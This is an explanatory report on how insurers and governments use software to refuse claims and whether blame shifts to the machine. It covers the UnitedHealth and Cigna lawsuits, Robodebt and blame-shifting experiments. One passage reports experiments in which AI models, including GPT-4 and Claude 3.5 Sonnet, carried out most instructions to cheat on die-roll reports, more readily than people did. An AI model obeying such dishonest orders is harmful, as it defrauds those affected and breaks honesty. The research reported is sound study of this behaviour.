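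How freely naviHealth's staff can use their own judgement is disputed. The health news site STAT reported in 2023 that the company had told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the length nH Predict forecast. On a 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours. If managers applied the target to an average, staff could have let some patients stay longer, but only if others left early. If managers enforced the target strictly, the company's claim that the tool only guides its staff would be hard to defend, even if a doctor signed every refusal.

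The complaint also alleges that over 90% of the refusals patients appeal are reversed, and that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. The 90% figure is an overturn rate, not an error rate for the software. It is plausible, given that federal inspectors found a 95% overturn rate on appeal for nursing facility refusals in June 2024. But they also found an appeal rate of 18%, which suggests that 0.2% is much too low.

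### A contract claim about who decides

The Minnesota judge in the UnitedHealth case, John Tunheim, dismissed most of the claims in February 2025 because the federal Medicare Act overrides them. To decide them, he would have had to judge whether patients were entitled to more care, a question Medicare's appeals process is supposed to settle.

The judge let two contract claims against UnitedHealth proceed. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) quotes his reasoning. UnitedHealth's coverage documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions about claims, and a court can ask whether the company kept that promise without deciding what any patient needed. In June 2025 he refused UnitedHealth's request to reconsider, but confirmed that the patients could sue only over breaches of the coverage documents.

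Drozd and Tunheim applied different laws, but each was left with a case about whether the insurer did what its documents promised. This gives the patients an unusually clear standard, because they don't have to prove that a refusal was medically wrong. It also limits what they can achieve, since an insurer that loses could try to remove the promise from next year's documents, unless another law requires a clinician to decide.

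The same focus affects how the patients calculate their losses. *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026) argues that members overpaid for plans under which medical staff were supposed to decide claims. Suppose a woman paid $600 a year for a plan that would have been worth only $550 to her if she had known that software would decide. On this theory she lost $50 a year, however much her nursing care cost. Such a loss is easier to calculate for thousands of people at once than the value of the care each of them missed, though it may be a small fraction of that value. In August 2026 UnitedHealth asked to add a defence that would protect prices filed with a regulator from this kind of claim. The patients' lawyers objected that it had waited too long.

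UnitedHealth has other defences that do not depend on how nH Predict works. In the *Joint Status Report* (2025), it reserved the right to argue that the Medicare Act overrides the remaining claims too, that the patients failed to complete the mandatory appeals process, and that they sued the wrong party. These are ordinary defences for an insurer, but they would also affect accountability. If the court accepted the argument about appeals, a patient too ill to finish an appeal could not challenge the system that refused her in court.

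### What UnitedHealth must disclose

UnitedHealth wanted the first stage of evidence-gathering to cover only whether nH Predict had replaced doctors in the named patients' cases, but the court refused. In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the company to produce documents going back to January 2017, more than two years before it began using the tool, so that the patients can compare its practices before and after.

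The company must hand over documents about how nH Predict works, what it was meant to achieve, and whether its designers intended it to replace doctors' decisions. It must also produce the records of its internal AI review board and any forecasts of how much buying naviHealth would save it on care after hospital. Documents about how naviHealth evaluated, paid and disciplined its care coordinators should show whether the coordinators had a target like the one STAT reported.

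In the discovery order, the magistrate judge did not require UnitedHealth to disclose nH Predict's source code, data or rules, because they were not relevant to a contract claim. The patients may therefore learn why the company wanted the tool and how it told staff to use it, but they may not be able to test whether the tool's forecasts were accurate. *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*, a commentary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, still took the order as a sign that courts may make insurers reveal how these tools work.

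### The Senate investigation

In October 2024 the majority staff of the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published *Refusal of Recovery*, a report on Medicare Advantage insurers and care after a hospital stay. The magistrate judge cited its finding that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for such care more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. She treated this as a reason to let the patients see older documents, but she has not ruled on what caused the increase.

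The timing fits the patients' account, but UnitedHealth had brought in naviHealth's staff, training and procedures as well as its software. The figure covers care after hospital in general, including rehabilitation hospitals and long-term hospitals, for which naviHealth says it does not use nH Predict. The patients offered no evidence to contradict this, and the magistrate judge accepted it. If refusals rose just as fast at those hospitals as at nursing facilities, naviHealth's general approach would explain the rise better than its forecasting tool.

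A higher refusal rate also doesn't show that the additional refusals were wrong. UnitedHealth points out that Congress created Medicare Advantage partly to control costs, and that the federal government expects insurers to limit unnecessary care. A company that had approved too much would refuse more once it started checking properly. Someone would need to examine a random sample of refusals from before and after 2019 to test that explanation.

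### Humana

Patients have brought a similar case, *Barrows v. Humana*, in a federal court in Kentucky. Georgetown Law's *Award damages to plaintiffs*, part of its database of health lawsuits, classes the case as a dispute over AI in Medicare Advantage and lists it as still at the stage of written arguments. The outcome could affect other insurers, because they often buy this work from the same suppliers. According to UnitedHealth's filing, naviHealth also manages care after patients leave hospital for other companies' Medicare Advantage plans.

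### What no court has decided

The next major decision in the Cigna and UnitedHealth cases is whether the patients can sue on behalf of everyone in their position. The Cigna dates are the ones the two sides proposed in August 2026, in the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), plus a trial date the court had already set. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gives the UnitedHealth dates.

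| Step | Cigna (California) | UnitedHealth |
|---|---|---|
| Patients ask to sue as a class | 29 October 2026 | 31 December 2026 |
| Insurer responds | 11 January 2027 | 4 March 2027 |
| Patients reply | 15 March 2027 | 5 April 2027 |
| Last major requests before trial | 17 May 2027 | 29 July 2027 |
| Trial | 30 November 2027 | Ready from about 6 December 2027 |

Cigna's patients may not find the case worth pursuing unless they can sue as a class, since few people would go to trial over a $350 test. Whether they can depends partly on the same disputed fact as the rest of the case, which is whether doctors considered each patient separately. Both insurers maintain that they did, and if so, a class action is much harder to justify. Cigna adds that each test has its own coverage policy, and that some patients appealed while others did not.

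No court has yet decided how much Cigna's doctors did to review claims before they signed the denials, whether nH Predict determined when UnitedHealth stopped paying, or whether either company expected to benefit from patients' reluctance to appeal. The documents the insurers are now producing could answer these questions, but many may never become public if the cases settle before trial.

Even if the patients win, the courts may not say how many of the refusals were wrong. Drozd has dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits, and Tunheim has ruled that the Medicare Act prevents him from deciding what care patients were owed. A jury could find that software made every disputed decision and still not consider whether Gene Lokken needed more time in the nursing facility.

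## Is the difficulty of contesting a purpose or a side effect?

Cigna estimated that few patients would appeal its refusals, and Australia's Department of Human Services left its phone number off letters about possible debts. Both facts are consistent with a plan to discourage challenges, but also with an ordinary effort to save money. To distinguish the two, we need to work out what an institution would do differently under each motive.

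### Four explanations

The simplest explanation is that software costs less than staff, and appeals may suffer because they need staff. Narayanan (2025) argues in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that institutions resist safeguards such as appeals because the labour involved undercuts a major motive for automating.

An institution may instead want to treat similar cases alike or catch people who claim too much. Such an institution would have no reason to discourage appeals that exposed its mistakes, though it might keep its fraud checks secret so that people couldn't evade them.

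Critics suspect that institutions make refusals hard to contest on purpose, because they keep the money when people give up, even if those people are right.

The obstacle may also result from drift, where nobody intends it but it persists because it saves money. Suppose a housing office asks one employee to cover its appeals line for a month and never replaces her. Callers who can't get through stop trying, so the line seems quiet, and hiring someone else would cost money. The political scientist Michael Lipsky observed that officials who deal with the public come to see their ways of coping with scarce resources as necessary to the job, so drift can survive criticism.

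Motives can also change. A manager might buy software to save staff time, learn three years later that hardly anyone appeals, and decide to leave things as they are. The difficulty of appealing began as a side effect, but she now keeps it on purpose.

### Five tests

Each explanation predicts different behaviour:

| Test | Lower cost | Consistency or fraud control | Discouraging challenges | Drift |
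|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it automate approvals as readily as refusals? | Yes, if they take up staff time | Yes for consistency, not always for fraud | Less readily | Either |
| Does it forecast or track low appeal rates? | To plan staffing | To find errors | To estimate what it will keep | No |
| Does it change a rule after losing appeals? | If that is cheaper than more appeals | Yes | No | Only once someone notices |
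| Does it hide the logic when asked? | Only if disclosure is expensive | Sometimes, to prevent cheating | Yes | Not deliberately |
| Does it make appealing harder when refusals rise? | Only through delays | No | Yes, with new hurdles | Only through neglect |

The next table applies the tests to the cases. It leaves out the Dutch benefits affair, where the software chose whom to check and did not refuse anyone. Much of the evidence on insurers comes from *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, whose staff reviewed over 280,000 pages from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, which owns the insurer Aetna. "Unknown" marks missing evidence.

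| Case | Approvals automated too? | Low appeals forecast or tracked? | Rule changed after losing? | Logic hidden? | Appeals harder as refusals rose? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | No, it sought only overpayments | Pilot measured non-response, not appeals | Not for over two years | Yes, including from the Ombudsman | At first, then somewhat easier |
| Idaho | Yes, one formula set all budgets | Unknown | Only after a court ruling | Yes, as a trade secret | Ended a staff review that often raised budgets; timing unknown |
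| Arkansas | Yes, some people gained hours | Unknown | Only after court rulings | Resisted an audit | Unknown |
| Michigan | No, it sought only fraud | Unknown | Reviewed old findings after a lawsuit | Unknown | Unknown |
| WISeR | Yes, and clinicians must review refusals | Unknown | Too early to tell | EFF sued to get records | Unknown |
| Cigna | Yes, by its own account | Yes, 5% | Unknown | Declined to answer detailed questions | Unknown |
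| UnitedHealth | Yes, in one model | Explored predicting appeals | Studied its reversals; effect unknown | Sought to limit disclosure | Unknown |
| CVS | Tested it, with limits based on savings | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Humana | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Rewrote templates to help defend refusals, before they rose |

The table has too many gaps to show how many institutions acted deliberately. The last column has the most gaps. It would be among the most informative if complete, because a new hurdle introduced just as refusals increase is hard to explain by cost-cutting alone.

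### Software that approves, people who refuse

Most of these institutions automated approvals as well as refusals, and some insurers let software approve requests but required that a person make any refusal. This suggests that they didn't buy software only to refuse people. But an insurer can still choose which approvals to automate based on how much money it might lose.

CVS distinguished between administrative costs, such as reviewers' salaries, and medical costs, meaning the care it paid for. In 2019 it tested a model that automatically approved admissions to hospitals and other facilities. For Medicare Advantage patients, the setting that maximised savings saved about $3.6 million overall, while the setting that maximised automatic approvals lost more than $400,000. The difference came from mistakes, which CVS defined as approvals its staff would have refused. These made up 1.5% of cases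 under the first setting and 2.1% under the second. CVS had worked out how much each additional approval might cost, but it did not use the model to decide admissions during the years that the Senate staff studied.

A 2022 CVS presentation estimated that automatically approving up to 174,000 initial reviews of admissions would save at most $13.3 million in administrative costs, or about $76 each. It put the medical savings from 225,000 refusals at $2.5 billion, or about $11,000 each. That year CVS also postponed a plan to require fewer prior authorisations because the lost savings were "too large to move forward".

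So CVS had a far stronger financial reason to refuse requests than to process them quickly. This doesn't show that it wanted appeals to be difficult, because a correct refusal saves money too. UnitedHealthcare's records are similarly ambiguous. Its managers learned in 2021 that a model that approved some requests and sent the rest to staff had increased refusals in testing. The committee tentatively approved the model. According to the minutes, refusals rose because of evidence that reviewers had previously missed. If so, the model made reviews more accurate.

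### Predicting who will appeal

A company may forecast appeals simply to plan staffing, so Cigna's forecast of a 5% appeal rate is suspicious mainly because the company also estimated how much it would save. Cigna's actual appeal and reversal rates might help show whether the difficulty was intended, but in a 2023 letter quoted by ProPublica, a member of Congress had to extrapolate from figures for other insurance.

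In December 2022, UnitedHealthcare employees discussed using machine learning to identify refusals that patients were likely to appeal. One email described the aim as "making the correct decision early in the process" to avoid appeals and reversals. The Senate staff suspected that the company was more interested in refusals likely to be appealed than in wrong refusals generally.

Suppose an insurer wrongly refuses 1,000 people, of whom 180 would appeal. Software that identified those 180 and approved them at once would spare them a delay. It would also prevent embarrassing reversals, but the other 820 would still go without care. If the insurer instead used past appeals to find out why its decisions were wrong, it could help all 1,000. The emails don't show which of these the company wanted, or whether it ever built the tool.

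UnitedHealth reversed 99.7% of the nursing facility refusals that patients appealed in June 2024, according to Healthcare Dive. An insurer that refused care freely and paid whoever objected would have a high reversal rate, but missing paperwork could also explain it. Comparing the files before and after each appeal would show how often the reviewer had received new information. The federal inspectors also found that refusal rates differed between for-profit and nonprofit insurers, which they thought might partly reflect financial incentives. But those incentives would affect human reviewers as well.

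### How institutions respond to a challenge

Pi and colleagues give the most systematic account of what institutions do when people challenge their AI systems. They included only disputes in which identifiable people had made specific demands of an identifiable institution. One researcher coded all 43 cases and two others each checked half. They disagreed on 12, mostly because the first coder had missed a source.

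The researchers found six kinds of response. Some institutions deny responsibility. The software company Workday, facing a lawsuit over discriminatory screening of job applicants, argued that it only supplied a tool to employers. Others deny or play down the harm, as Arkansas officials did when they stressed that some people had received more hours of care, although nearly half had lost a substantial number. Some restrict who can challenge them or where. Others defend the algorithm as the better choice, sometimes by blaming the staff who use it. After a false facial recognition match led to a woman's arrest in Detroit, the police chief blamed "poor investigative work". Institutions also avoid scrutiny by keeping their systems secret, as teachers in Houston found when they tried to examine the software that rated them. Finally, institutions make limited concessions or delay, as Arkansas did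 when it restored some plaintiffs' care but resisted a wider audit.

These tactics make contesting harder, whatever the institution's original motive, but they are weak evidence of that motive because almost any organisation will defend itself once sued. Its lawyers may not have been involved in buying the software, and may use arguments nobody had thought of at the time. Air Canada, for example, told a passenger misled by its chatbot that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions", but the airline is unlikely to have bought the chatbot in order to make that argument.

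Hiding a system's logic when sued is weak evidence that an institution automated to discourage challenges. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose one in five institutions automates for this reason, and 80% of those would hide the logic if sued. Suppose 70% of the others would hide it too, perhaps because a vendor insisted. Learning that an institution had hidden its logic would then raise the chance that it had this motive only from 20% to about 22%. A planning document that counted unappealed mistakes as savings would be much stronger evidence. If 30% of the institutions with this motive wrote one, but only 1% of the others did, finding one would raise the chance from 20% to 88%.

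Public sources also don't reveal an institution's internal reasoning, as Pi and colleagues acknowledge.

An institution's response to a challenge is better evidence of why it keeps a system. In 2019, Human Services recalculated a debt to prevent a test case from reaching judgment. An official, Craig Storen, told the royal commission that the department still believed averaging was valid. Commissioner Holmes replied, "If you were so confident about that, why not proceed", as InDaily's *Department ignored legal advice on robodebt* (2022) reports. The exchange is weak evidence of why the government adopted Robodebt in 2015, but it suggests that by 2019 officials preferred to avoid a ruling.

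### Obstruction before computers

Offices discouraged people long before they had software to do it. Lipsky, in *Street Level Bureaucracy*, mentions a New York welfare office that closed at noon to avoid admitting more applicants than its staff could process that day. In 1984 he gave the name "bureaucratic disentitlement" to cuts that authorities make through obscure administrative actions or inaction, without openly changing the law. Because it includes inaction, the term covers drift as well as deliberate obstruction.

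Los Angeles County provides unusually direct evidence of intent. Gary Blasi's *Litigation Strategies for Addressing Bureaucratic Disentitlement* describes the county's programme for destitute people in the late 1980s. Blasi was a legal aid lawyer on the team suing the county, so his account is partisan, but it draws on the county's own documents and testimony.

In 1983 the county was turning away hundreds of homeless applicants because they had no identity documents. Welfare workers said that how strictly they enforced the requirement depended on demand. That December, lawyers counted 206 vacancies in hotels that accepted the county's vouchers. A court then stopped the county from withholding emergency shelter over missing documents, and within about two weeks fewer than 12 vacancies remained. In 1984 a senior official said publicly that the application process was "designed to be rough"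 and "quite frankly to be exclusionary".

The county later used computers for the same purpose. Shortly before a trial, it agreed to raise benefits, and within months it began requiring people to submit a monthly form to stay eligible. A computer system tracked recipients so that the county could cut them off within a day of a missed form or appointment. Another system ended benefits automatically, although a welfare worker received a notice and could stop a mistaken termination. The county expected this to save nearly $10 million, even though it estimated that 75% to 80% of the people it cut off would reapply immediately. Much of the saving presumably came from the gap before their benefits resumed. The county's forecast is close to a planning document that counts mistakes as savings, but the county was already using paperwork to exclude people before it had the computers.

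### How strong is the case for a deliberate purpose?

Los Angeles shows that the suspicion is plausible. Records from the insurer Humana also show it preparing to win appeals. In 2019 it revised the templates its reviewers used to explain refusals, and a lead medical director wrote that the changes would help the company "uphold a denial on appeal". Fuller explanations might also help patients, but the director didn't mention that benefit. Humana's refusal rate for long-term hospitals rose by 54% between 2020 and 2022.

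Some of the obstacles would also have been very easy to avoid or remove. Human Services could have printed a phone number on its letters, and Idaho could have kept its process for reconsidering budgets instead of abolishing it. Drift is a poor explanation for an obstacle that someone deliberately created, or that managers kept after learning its effects.

However, none of this required advanced software. Humana's templates relied on wording, and the Senate staff couldn't tell how much the company used automation. An institution that only wants to discourage people can close its office early, as the one in New York did. Software may even be a poor choice, because it leaves records that a court can order the institution to produce.

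Carelessness also explains a good deal. In the preface to its report, as excerpted by Self Employed Australia, the royal commission remarks on "how little interest there seems to have been" in whether Robodebt was legal, and on how rushed the scheme was. Elizabeth Bundy, the appeals manager who never read the first major ruling against averaging, said that a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 tribunal decisions a year, according to The New Daily. Even if a department cannot read every decision, it can single out those that reject one of its main policies.

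Narayanan suggests that many employers use hiring software without evidence that it works because they don't care whether it does. Traditional interviews are not very effective either, so these employers lose little and save money. They may never have considered whether applicants can appeal.

Cost is the best-supported reason for adopting these systems. No evidence yet shows that any institution in the table bought its software mainly to discourage challenges. There is much stronger evidence that some institutions knowingly kept an obstacle to challenges in place, especially in Robodebt, where officials continued the scheme after the pilot had shown that most people did not respond.

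### Does purpose matter?

Many legal claims don't depend on purpose. Idaho violated due process whether it kept its formula secret to save money, to protect a trade secret or to discourage appeals. Patients suing UnitedHealth need to show that the company broke its promise about who would decide, but they don't need to prove its motive.

Other claims depend on what officials knew. In 2024 the lawyers for Robodebt's victims added a claim of misfeasance in public office, according to North Coast Voices' *Robodebt State of Play in Sept 2024* (2024). Such a claim generally requires showing that officials knew they were exceeding their powers, or recklessly ignored the possibility. The lawyers relied on evidence from the royal commission that some senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful. The government then settled, so no court decided what the officials had known. It agreed to pay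 more than four times what it had paid in the original case, which suggests that evidence of knowledge was valuable.

Purpose also affects how much blame people deserve. A manager who hopes that sick patients will give up is worse than one who never thought about it. But a manager who knows they are giving up, and could cheaply help them, can't excuse herself by saying she only wanted to save money.

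The motive behind an obstacle matters to reform mainly because it affects whether a remedy will last. If the obstacle developed gradually without anyone intending it, telling the right person may be enough. Pi and colleagues found four disputes that ended within the year they began, including one over an algorithm that graded British students' exams. In each, the harm was obvious, people could trace it to a particular decision, and the institution had an alternative it could easily adopt.

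An institution that wants to exclude people can replace each obstacle it loses, so reformers would have to make wrong refusals unprofitable, for example by fining the institution for errors found in random audits. In Los Angeles, Blasi and his colleagues brought six lawsuits against separate parts of the system. The number of homeless applicants the county helped each month rose from 1,954 in January 1984 to 5,603 by December 1988, but the county had also introduced the monthly form and the computer that cut off people who missed it.

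## Does blame move to the machine?

People can blame a machine without blaming its owner any less, because blame is not a fixed amount to be divided. An institution gains only if people blame it less than they would if a clerk had made the same refusal. Most of the research consists of experiments with students and online volunteers, and few of them measure exactly this difference.

### Delegating an unfair choice

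People shifted blame onto each other long before they had software. In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) used money to measure how well this works. Students in Zurich played in groups of four, each with a decision-maker, a deputy and two recipients. The decision-maker could split 20 points fairly, with 5 for each player, or unfairly, with 9 each for himself and the deputy and 1 for each recipient, or he could leave the choice to the deputy. A recipient could then spend one point to take up to seven away from the other players, and the researchers used these deductions to measure blame.

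In the main version, with 144 students, recipients took an average of 4.27 points from a decision-maker who chose the unfair split himself. If he delegated and the deputy chose the unfair split, they took only 1.31 points from him and 3.96 from the deputy. The total hardly changed, so the blame had moved to the deputy. Decision-makers seem to have expected this, since 17% delegated when recipients could not punish anyone and 56% when recipients could. In a version with ten rounds, recipients did not become harsher towards decision-makers who delegated, and delegation became more common.

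In another version, which is closer to automation, the decision-maker could leave the choice to a computerised die that everyone knew had a 40% chance of picking the unfair split. When the die picked it, recipients took 2.98 points from the decision-maker, compared with 4.64 when he chose the unfair split himself. Delegating to the die therefore reduced his punishment by about 36%, less than the reduction of about 69% from delegating to a person. Recipients could not take points from the die, and most of the missing punishment was not shifted to anyone else.

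Unlike many people who are refused a benefit, these players knew exactly who had chosen what. An institution's software also differs from a die, because the institution can test and change the software. People may therefore hold an institution more responsible for its software than they held these players for the die.

Using an intermediary can also backfire. In *Shifting blame*, Garofalo and Rott had either the decision-maker or a spokesperson announce how money would be divided. When a spokesperson announced an unfair division and there was room to shift blame, recipients punished both the decision-maker and the spokesperson more often and more heavily. The researchers attribute this to how the spokespersons delivered the news. An institution that sends its refusals through a chatbot or a form letter might provoke a similar reaction, although the experiment involved only people.

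### Delegating to a machine that fails

Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022), in *Hiding Behind Machines*, tested delegation to software directly. They had 149 people at a German university solve ten logic puzzles. Each participant then chose whether another person's payment would depend on the participant's own answers or on those of an agent. For about half the participants, the agent was another person, and for the rest it was an algorithm that made as many mistakes as the people in the room. The person whose payment was at stake could raise or cut the participant's earnings by up to €4.

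When things went badly, people who had delegated to an algorithm received an average of €1.30, compared with €0.85 for those who had relied on their own answers, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.041). Among participants who could delegate to a person, the averages were €0.83 and €0.73, which did not differ significantly. Feier and colleagues concluded that it may be easier to avoid punishment by delegating to a machine than to a person.

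The evidence for that comparison is weak. Delegating to a machine brought an advantage of about 44 cents and delegating to a person about 10 cents, but the researchers did not report a test of whether those advantages differed. A rough calculation from their published figures gives a p-value of about 0.2, meaning that a gap at least this large would appear about one time in five if there were no real difference. Participants also did not delegate significantly more often to the machine than to a person, so they do not seem to have chosen it to avoid blame.

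Unlike an institution that refuses a claim, the person delegating in the experiment also had nothing to gain from the failure. An insurer that wrongly refuses a claim keeps the money, which gives people a reason to suspect it.

*Does AI and human advice mitigate punishment for selfish behavior* (2025) examines a situation more like that of an official who receives a recommendation. People punished selfish decision-makers who had followed selfish advice less than those who had received no advice. The punishment was the same whether the advice came from an AI or a person, but people considered decision-makers more responsible when they had followed the AI. An official who can point to a recommendation may get some protection, but a colleague's recommendation might protect him as well as a machine's.

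### Outrage at biased software

The largest set of experiments concerns hiring, which is closer to a real refusal. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues described a technology company that hired almost no women because its screener rated female applicants lower. Some participants read that the screener was a human personnel specialist, and the others read that it was an algorithm.

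In the main test of outrage, 770 Americans rated the specialist's actions 73 out of 100 and the algorithm's 61, a small to medium gap of 0.42 standard deviations. In a British sample of about 1,500 people, the gap was 0.26. The researchers found that people were less outraged by the algorithm because they thought it was less motivated by prejudice. When the researchers told participants that the algorithm came from a company known for mistreating women, participants were as outraged by it as by the specialist.

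Among 155 employees of Norwegian technology firms, those who said they knew more about AI showed a larger difference between their outrage at the human and their outrage at the algorithm.

These questions were about the discriminatory actions, but accountability depends on how people see the company. Bigman and colleagues asked another 458 people how outraged they were at the company, before and after telling them about the discrimination. Beforehand, outrage averaged 24 if the company used an algorithm and 11 if it used a specialist, because many participants disliked the idea of software screening applicants. Afterward, the averages were 65 and 60, which was not a significant difference, so the company did not face less outrage for having used software. Outrage rose less when the company used an algorithm, but only because it had started higher.

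A different study in the series did find a small benefit for companies that used an algorithm. Some of its 211 participants judged two companies, one with a biased algorithm and one with a biased specialist. Their negative ratings averaged 54 for the company with the algorithm and 60 for the one with the specialist. But participants who instead read about companies that hired unusually many women gave less credit to the one with the algorithm, so an institution that uses software to reduce blame may also get less praise.

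All the participants were onlookers, and the stories presented the discrimination as fact. Someone who has just lost her home care may react differently, and she usually has no proof that the decision was wrong. The results may also depend on the kind of wrong. People may doubt that software can dislike women, but they are more likely to suspect greed when an insurer's software refuses valid claims, because the insurer has an obvious financial motive whether or not it uses software.

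*People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) reports the opposite, even for sexism. In four studies with 1,252 participants, people considered an algorithm more motivated by sexism than a human who did the same thing. Bigman worked on both projects, so rivalry between research groups alone doesn't explain the conflict. The later result comes from a conference poster, but it suggests that the reduced outrage depends on details of the story or on what people have recently heard about AI.

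In three studies reported in *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024), people blamed an AI more if they thought it had something like a human mind. This could help an institution that gives its software a name and a friendly manner, but only if people then blame the institution less. When Bigman and colleagues described a hiring algorithm as having humanlike tastes and opinions, participants thought it was more prejudiced but were no more or less outraged overall.

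### The worker closest to the machine

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described a different way for an institution to escape blame, which she calls a "moral crumple zone". A worker with little control over an automated system takes the blame when the system fails, which protects the system and the organisation behind it. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

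Suppose an insurer's software wrongly marks a claim for refusal, and a doctor who has been told to review hundreds of claims an hour signs the refusal. The insurer could blame the software by calling the refusal a technical error. It could also blame the doctor by saying that the software only made a suggestion, much as UnitedHealth says its forecasting tool only advises. Both explanations leave out the manager who set the doctor's workload. The doctor is excused if people blame the software, but not if they decide that a human should have caught the mistake.

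Experiments confirm that people sometimes blame someone who could not have prevented the harm. *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary* (Oexl, 2013) reports a version of the Zurich game in which the deputy could choose only between two unfair outcomes. Recipients still punished the deputy more than they did when the decision-maker chose an unfair outcome directly, and decision-makers who used a deputy escaped some punishment and earned more. But recipients did not punish the deputy more when he could only start a random draw. Perhaps people blame a worker only if she appears to have had a choice, and her signature on a refusal gives that appearance.

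The best recent evidence on an official decision points the other way. Liu and Li (2026), in *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution in a human–AI legal decision*, gave 300 adults a story about a legal decision that was flawed because it underweighted mitigating information. In one version, AI only searched and organised documents for a human reviewer. In another, it wrote a recommendation that the reviewer could check and change. In the last, it did most of the analysis, and the reviewer mainly looked for obvious procedural errors before confirming the result.

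| AI's role | Reviewer's responsibility (1–7) | AI's responsibility (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Organised documents | 5.56 | 1.99 |
| Wrote a recommendation | 4.44 | 3.22 |
| Did most of the analysis | 3.87 | 4.76 |

Participants held the reviewer less responsible as the AI did more, so they did not make the reviewer a crumple zone. The responsibility they assigned to the reviewer fell by nearly two standard deviations between the first version and the last, which is a large effect. Feier and colleagues cite earlier research with a similar result, in which people put less blame on humans who monitored an AI than on humans who worked without one.

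Participants may have been right to hold the reviewer less responsible, because the stories also gave the reviewer less authority to prevent the mistake as the AI's role grew. Liu and Li did not ask about the institution that had set up the process, so their results can't show whether it escaped blame. Someone who held the reviewer less responsible might have blamed the court or agency more for giving the reviewer so little to do.

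Institutions also have more control over what people are told than these experiments allow. Participants read an accurate description of what the reviewer could do, but the public may hear only that a qualified professional approved the decision. Pi and colleagues link the moral crumple zone to the Detroit police chief who blamed his officers, not the facial recognition software, for a mistaken arrest. They add that blaming the human operator is sometimes valid. Someone has to find out how much time, information and authority the operator had to tell whether it is.

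### Vague instructions and dishonest results

Delegating to a machine may also change how people behave before anyone blames them. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, paid Americans according to the die rolls they reported, so that participants could earn more by lying. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When they delegated the reports to a machine, the result depended on how they gave their instructions:

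- About 75% were honest if they had to write a rule stating what the machine should report for each roll.
- About 50% were honest if they chose example data for it to learn from.
- About 15% were honest if they set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

The first experiment had 597 participants, and a second with 801 gave very similar results. Köbis and colleagues argue that vague instructions let people profit from cheating without explicitly asking for it. Few people chose the honest setting, but the 15% figure makes participants look somewhat worse than they were, because the researchers counted any setting short of full accuracy as at least partial cheating.

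The difference between a rule and a goal appears in real refusals. An official who has to write "spread a year's income evenly over every fortnight" can see what the rule will do to someone who worked for only half the year. An official who asks a vendor to "reduce overpayments" can avoid thinking about how the vendor will do it. But she could give the same vague order to a human manager, so the vagueness may matter more than whether a machine carries out the order. In the die-roll task, participants who wrote instructions in ordinary language asked machines to cheat no more often than they asked people to. In a similar task about taxes, they asked machines to cheat only slightly more often.

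The AI models obeyed more readily than people did. People carried out roughly 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, even though the researchers paid them to comply, while the models carried out about 60% to 95%. The models included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current systems. But an institution that replaces its staff with software loses people who might object to a bad order, as the compliance officer Colleen Taylor did in Robodebt.

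These experiments measured dishonesty, not blame, and nobody punished the participants. They support the idea that distance from the details makes it easier to do wrong, but they don't show that institutions automate to get that distance.

### Air Canada's chatbot

Courts and tribunals have to decide who is legally responsible, and they may be less sympathetic than the public to a company that blames its software. The best-known case of a company trying this is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided in February 2024. Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that a passenger could buy a ticket and claim the discount afterwards. The airline's actual policy did not allow this, and Air Canada refused to pay.

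The phrase "separate legal entity" comes from the tribunal, though Pi and colleagues, like many others, attribute the argument to Air Canada. According to the decision, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, and did not explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that the airline was "in effect" suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The most famous example of a company blaming its AI is therefore his interpretation of a broader argument, which would also have covered a human clerk.

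Rivers rejected the argument. He found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, and that it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. He awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

The case is a limited guide to automated refusals. The chatbot gave wrong information but did not decide whether Moffatt would get the money. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions do not bind other courts. Moffatt also had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, which made the mistake much easier to prove than a hidden error in a score would be.

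### Workday and the employers

A more common defence is that another company made the decision. In 2023 Derek Mobley sued Workday in a federal court in California. Many employers use Workday's software to screen job applicants. Mobley alleged that he had applied for more than 100 jobs through its software without success, and that its tools discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday replied that its customers made the hiring decisions.

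The judge, Rita Lin, dismissed the first version of the complaint in January 2024 but let Mobley revise it. That July she ruled that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent if, as Mobley alleged, the employers had delegated the job of rejecting applicants to it. She saw no legal reason to treat delegating that job to software differently from delegating it to a person. She dismissed the claims that Workday was an employment agency and that it had discriminated intentionally. She allowed the claims, which do not require proof of intent, that its tools had disproportionately excluded protected groups.

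In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval for the age discrimination claim to proceed as a collective action, which other applicants aged 40 or over could join. Neither ruling decided whether the software had discriminated. Pi and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the case was unresolved, partly because responsibility is spread across one vendor, many employers and thousands of applicants.

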